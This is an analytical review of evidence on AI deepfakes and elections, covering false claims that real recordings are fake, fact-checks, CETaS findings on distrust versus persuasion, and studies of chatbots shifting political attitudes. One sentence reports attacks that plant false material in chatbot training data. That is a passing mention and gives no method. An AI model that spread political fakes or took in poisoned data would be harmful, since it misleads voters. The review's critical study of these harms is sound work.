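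False denials might work better against audio than against video, since the listener has no face to watch, but the evidence is very thin. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated, saying it had become easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Judging by the public's reactions, his denial fooled fewer people than a real deepfake in the same study, and it met with less trust and more uncertainty. People's judgments depended on the reputation of the source and on whether the accompanying story suited their politics. The comparison can't show whether Ardol kept more support than he would have by staying silent, and his reputation may explain the result.

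The newer evidence gives little reason to rely on video as a safeguard. Its protection was already incomplete in November 2022, and the tools for making fake video have improved greatly since. But none of the later experiments repeats the comparison between a deepfake claim and silence, so it remains unproven that video now protects less than it did. If falsely calling a video fake does win back support today, the best available estimate of the gain is still the 0.14 SD or less from Study 4.

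### What fact-checks do to a false denial

In Study 2, Schiff and colleagues added a group that read the politician's claim of misinformation and then a correction from a supposedly non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The organisation noted that the politician disputed the story, but it reported evidence that he "did make the comments as originally reported". With the correction, the gain from the denial dropped from 0.077 SD to −0.012 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

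The researchers conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because their study found hardly any dividend to eliminate. A correction that cancels a borderline gain of 0.08 SD might only reduce a gain of 0.2 SD. The test also covered only text and only informational uncertainty. The researchers did not test a correction against a politician's claim that his enemies are lying about him, which gives his supporters a reason to distrust the fact-checker too.

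The researchers also acknowledge that the fact-checker had the last word in their experiment, whereas a real politician would answer back and might drown out the correction. Respondents had no strong feelings about these largely forgotten scandals, which probably made their beliefs easier to correct. Few people look for corrections. When the researchers offered links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end of the survey, fewer than 2% of respondents clicked on them.

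In the Dutch experiment, a false fact-check discredited a genuine video, so fact-checks can undermine belief in a true story as well as restore it. A politician's allies could publish what looks like an independent analysis calling a real recording a deepfake, and voters would have to choose between two conflicting fact-checks.

Real fact-checkers also often can't be as definite as the one in Study 2, which could state plainly that the politician had made the remarks. DUBAWA, for example, could say only that Senator Oshiomhole's video was "likely real". These experiments did not test whether such a cautious verdict can undo a confident denial.

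## Whether general distrust is growing and outweighs persuasion by fakes

The claim about diffuse distrust covers everything voters see, whereas experiments on false denials deal with one politician and one story at a time. The claim rests largely on CETaS's research on the 2024 elections. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to Parliament in January 2025, Sam Stockwell, the lead author of CETaS's election reports, says that CETaS found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result. Stockwell argues that the fakes still did indirect damage, because some voters no longer knew whether the election material they saw was authentic.

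### How little the fakes changed

CETaS confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election campaign and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. It found far more in the United States, though still a moderate number, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). Stockwell says the fakes had so little effect because they were few compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed them often already agreed with the message.

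Such counts vary depending on who compiles them. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, searched 482 news articles and identified 14 AI cases in France alone between January and July 2024. Its list included parody and voter profiling and covered a longer period than the CETaS count, but both counts are small.

The evidence that fakes reached only people who already agreed with them is weaker. CETaS traced how three prominent American deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to well-known figures with right-leaning views, and the video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. But people also watch videos without sharing them, and an account with millions of followers can reach undecided voters whatever its owner believes.

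Surveys of what people remember have a different flaw. People can report only the fakes they have recognised or heard about later, so these surveys miss the ones that fooled them completely. In the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Stockwell told MPs in May 2026 that about 6% of British voters in one poll could recall seeing a specific political deepfake during the 2024 campaign. When Florence Eshalomi, who chaired the session, asked how many of them had recognised it as a deepfake, Stockwell had no figure.

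Barari, Lucas and Munger surveyed 5,724 Americans in late 2020 and found little evidence that deepfake videos are unusually deceptive. The videos did worsen people's opinion of the politician shown, but about as much as other fake news and conventional attack advertisements did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. This suggests that deepfakes can affect opinion but add little to older methods.

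A fake may also do harm without deceiving anyone. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fabricated. The BBC correspondent Marianna Spring told the same committee that some people comment under AI videos that they know the video is AI but agree with it. Neither effect is persuasion by fakes, so a researcher who looks only for deceived voters will miss both.

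The 2024 figures are also getting old. During the English local elections of May 2026, the Electoral Commission, Britain's election regulator, analysed 900,000 posts in a pilot and found ten concerning examples. But it was looking for deepfakes that might damage the election process, for example by misleading people about how to vote, and much political AI video doesn't do this. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* cites research by the non-profit Reset Tech on more than 150 YouTube channels that pushed anti-Labour narratives and fabricated accusations, and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. In a British poll from May 2026, 45% of people said they had seen a deepfake of Donald Trump and 36% one of Keir Starmer (Cooke, 2026). The poll asked a different question from the one behind the 6% figure, so the two don't measure a rise, but it would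 be rash to assume exposure is still as low as in 2024.

The abstract of CETaS's November 2025 update, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), lists financial scams, attempts to manipulate results by lowering turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk. It adds that some political parties and attacks that plant false material in the data chatbots learn from were making matters worse. Most of these are direct harms. For example, a voter who stays home because of a fake announcement loses her vote whether or not she still trusts the news.

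### The evidence of confusion

CETaS relies mainly on online comments for the second step. Stockwell told MPs that people commenting on political content often asked how they could tell whether it was a deepfake, and that some remained unsure even after fact-checkers had debunked it. When Joe Biden announced on television that he was withdrawing from the 2024 race, some Americans called the real broadcast fake, citing his supposedly unnatural skin colour.

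In Britain, a false rumour spread that a Reform UK candidate did not exist, because the candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited. The candidate received online abuse. The case shows that suspicion of AI can harm an innocent person even when no deepfake is involved, though it is not an example of the liar's dividend.

CETaS published a count of viral fakes but not of confused comments, so the two can't be compared. Commenters who ask whether a video is real also haven't necessarily lost trust. They may be doing what media literacy teachers recommend, and Stockwell himself said it was right for people to be sceptical.

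The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, examined a random sample of 300 posts from X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the American election and mentioned AI (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024, *Disconnected from reality*). Users who judged whether an item was authentic were wrong 52% of the time, and they mistook real material for AI more often than the reverse. Among posts that discussed AI without referring to a specific item, 44% or 45% (the report gives both figures) accused a candidate, party or group of voters of systematically using AI to deceive.

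In one case, a user claimed to have run a phone call from Biden to Harris through a detector, which gave a 98% probability that it was AI. The post got 5 million views, and many people took it as proof. The detector's company said that the user had uploaded a different clip.

The 52% figure does not measure how often voters misjudge what they see, because it comes from a sample of posts that mention AI. If 1,000 people watch a genuine speech, 990 accept it without comment and ten post that it is AI, the sample can include only the ten. The sample is also small. If all 300 posts had judged a specific item, random error alone would be about six percentage points either way, and since many had not, the true margin is wider. The report also gives conflicting figures for how many users who misjudged an item had tried detection tools or visual clues, with 13% in one place and 58% in another.

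Jacobs and colleagues treat the broad accusations as a sign that voters are losing faith in information generally, but many look more like partisanship. Someone who says everything from the Harris campaign is AI has not stopped believing in recordings, and may well accept every clip their own side posts. Only some of the posts, such as one from a user who no longer knew where to "seek reality", express general distrust.

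### Experiments on doubt

Experiments can test whether fakes cause doubt, at least in the short term. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed versions of BuzzFeed's fake video of Barack Obama to a large representative sample of British people. Viewers were more likely to feel uncertain than to be misled, and those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media. This is the best early evidence for the ranking of harms that CETaS later proposed.

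The link between uncertainty and trust is the weaker of the two findings. Researchers can randomly assign people to watch a video, but they can't randomly assign uncertainty, and people who are easily unsettled may trust social media less anyway. The result also applies only to news on social media, where some distrust is sensible. When the researchers summarised the study for the *Washington Post*, editors headlined it *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. Chadwick (2020) warned in *New article*, a post on his website, that the headline "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

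*Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 review by Simon and Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes a small German experiment from 2024. People who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. Simon and Altay point out that each participant saw one short clip and that nobody checked later whether the doubt lasted.

Warnings about deepfakes can also cause doubt. Chesney and Citron predicted that educating the public about deepfakes would help liars. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested a similar claim in two survey experiments. Telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve the political videos they then watched, including real ones, but no better at distinguishing real from fake.

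An invented example shows why that combination is harmful. A viewer sees 1,000 political videos, 100 of them fake. At first she rejects 40% of the fakes and 20% of the real videos. A warning makes her more suspicious of everything, and both rates rise by 20 percentage points.

| | Fakes rejected | Real videos rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 240 |
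| After the warning | 60 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 400 |

She now catches 50% more fakes but makes far more mistakes overall, because she also doubts more real items, and most of what she sees is real. Researchers who tested her only on fakes would conclude that the warning worked.

This matters for newer results that seem to contradict Ternovski and colleagues. One researcher, writing in The Conway Daily Sun, reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. That would be good news if participants still believed authentic videos as readily as before, but otherwise the training may have taught them to distrust videos in general as much as to tell real ones from fakes.

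Warning labels on individual videos may not make people distrust other videos, though the evidence is slight. In *Deepfakes*, a student dissertation from the London School of Economics, 163 people sorted eight real videos and eight fakes, and some participants saw warnings on four of the fakes. The warnings neither improved accuracy nor made people doubt the other videos, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. Participants sorted about 60% of the videos correctly and leaned towards calling them real. If disbelief had become the normal reaction to video, they should have leaned towards calling them fake.

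### Trust over time

Short-term doubt in an experiment doesn't show that public trust is declining, and most polls cited as evidence of a decline don't measure trust. In the British poll from May 2026, 43% were not confident that they could identify a deepfake online and 38% were. An earlier British study found that 87.4% of people were concerned about deepfakes affecting the election result. Simon and Altay cite an eight-country survey in which 84% were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Each of these surveys measured worry or self-confidence, and only once. A person can doubt her ability to spot deepfakes and still trust the BBC, perhaps more than before, because she now needs someone to check for her.

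Simon and Altay expect something like this. Since people also weigh a video's source, as Harris argued, they may become choosier about whom they trust instead of doubting everything. That fits an anecdote in PoliticsHome about the Conservative MP George Freeman. After a deepfake showed him defecting to Reform UK in October 2025, he went out to reassure his constituents, and many told him that the attack had made them value an MP they could talk to. But Freeman fears that voters across the country will "switch off, and turnout will collapse".

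Even a clear fall in trust would be hard to blame on AI. The decline began before deepfakes, and trust in news also depends on partisanship, habit and how openly journalists work, most of which AI does not directly affect.

Other things that could affect trust changed as AI spread. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) notes that major platforms cut moderation and weakened their verification systems just as synthetic media became cheaper and more convincing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate told the committee that it had analysed about 8 million comments aimed at politicians. It found that abusive comments trebled between the six months before Meta announced a policy change in January 2025 and the six months after. If trust in politics fell in 2025, a researcher would have to separate the effect of AI from that of the abuse.

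Comparing different kinds of trust could help separate AI's effect on distrust from that of older causes. If AI is the cause, confidence in video and audio should fall faster than confidence in courts or local councils, and faster among people who see more synthetic media. A decline at the same rate everywhere would point to older causes. Simon and Altay, reviewing the evidence in mid-2025, found little sign that generative AI had led to widespread doubt about information in general. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a single false denial did not lower trust in the media.

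### Alarm as a cause

Some of the distrust may come from warnings about AI. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, an extract from their review, Simon and Altay argue that voters who constantly hear that AI can swing elections may doubt a result that AI didn't affect. The danger is greatest after a close race, when the losing side is looking for an explanation. Simon and Altay cite a study of the 2024 American election in which four out of five people worried about AI's role in misinformation, and those who consumed more news about AI worried more. The news may not have caused the worry, since people who are already worried may seek it out.

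The experiments by Ternovski and colleagues are better evidence, because in them information about deepfakes made people doubt real videos. CETaS largely accepts the point. In its evidence to Parliament, it blames the rumour about the Reform UK candidate on "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI, and warns that negative speculation could itself damage confidence in elections. In *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025), CETaS's director, Alexander Babuta, says that malicious content and the fear of interference can be "equally damaging to democracy".

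This leaves CETaS in an awkward position, since its warning that AI erodes trust is itself alarming news about AI. It also affects what should count as an AI harm. Removing fakes should help if they cause the distrust, but if the coverage causes it, a well-publicised campaign against deepfakes could increase distrust even while reducing their number.

### Unequal standards of evidence

CETaS holds persuasion to a stricter standard of evidence than distrust. It counts a fake as having mattered only if it measurably changed a result, so even a video with millions of views doesn't count unless someone can show that it changed votes. As evidence of distrust, CETaS accepts confused comments and a rumour about one candidate. Distrust wouldn't meet the stricter standard either, because nobody has measured a loss of trust and traced it to AI.

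Persuasion meets the looser standard. Spring told MPs about "decline porn", videos (often AI-generated) that make British cities look more run-down than they are. Quite a few people told her that such content had affected how they voted in the local elections. Their accounts are no worse as evidence than the comments CETaS read, and they describe changed votes. Distrust ranks above persuasion only when the two are held to different standards.

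CETaS could fairly reply that persuasion should show up within a single campaign, while trust may erode over many years, so a lack of measured damage by 2024 is less reassuring about trust than about votes. That is a reason to keep measuring trust, but it does not show that the slower harm is larger.

CETaS itself is more careful than some people who cite it. Stockwell told MPs that confusion about what is real was "one of the bigger threats", which leaves room for others. He also emphasised the pornographic deepfakes made in 2024 of female British politicians, many of whom said they felt distressed. This harm is separate from persuasion and distrust. If such attacks discourage women from standing, they change who is on the ballot, and no study of voters' beliefs would detect that.

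### Persuasion without fakes

Simon and Altay would reject both halves of the CETaS ranking. They think AI's effects on elections are overstated in general, largely because voters are hard to persuade by any method. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. They also see little reason to expect AI companions to change users' politics by argument, since even long-term romantic partners rarely seem to change each other's that way.

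Their review appeared in July 2025, before two large sets of experiments on whether conversations with AI chatbots change people's political attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science*, and Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, published the results later that year. The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative, summarising them in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, says that conversational AI shifted political attitudes in several countries and on hundreds of issues, with larger effects than traditional campaigning. The group argues that this matters more than deepfakes, which it calls only the most visible part of the risk.

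Chatbots could outperform traditional campaigning and still have little effect if the average effect of traditional campaigning is close to zero, and people whose attitudes change after a conversation in an experiment may not change their vote. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign must first get voters to start a conversation and stay in it. That may be getting easier, since Full Fact reports that chatbots and AI search tools are rapidly becoming a common way to find political information.

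A chatbot can argue for a candidate without fabricating a recording or passing for a human. Counts of viral deepfakes and surveys that ask people whether they can still believe what they see therefore miss this kind of influence.
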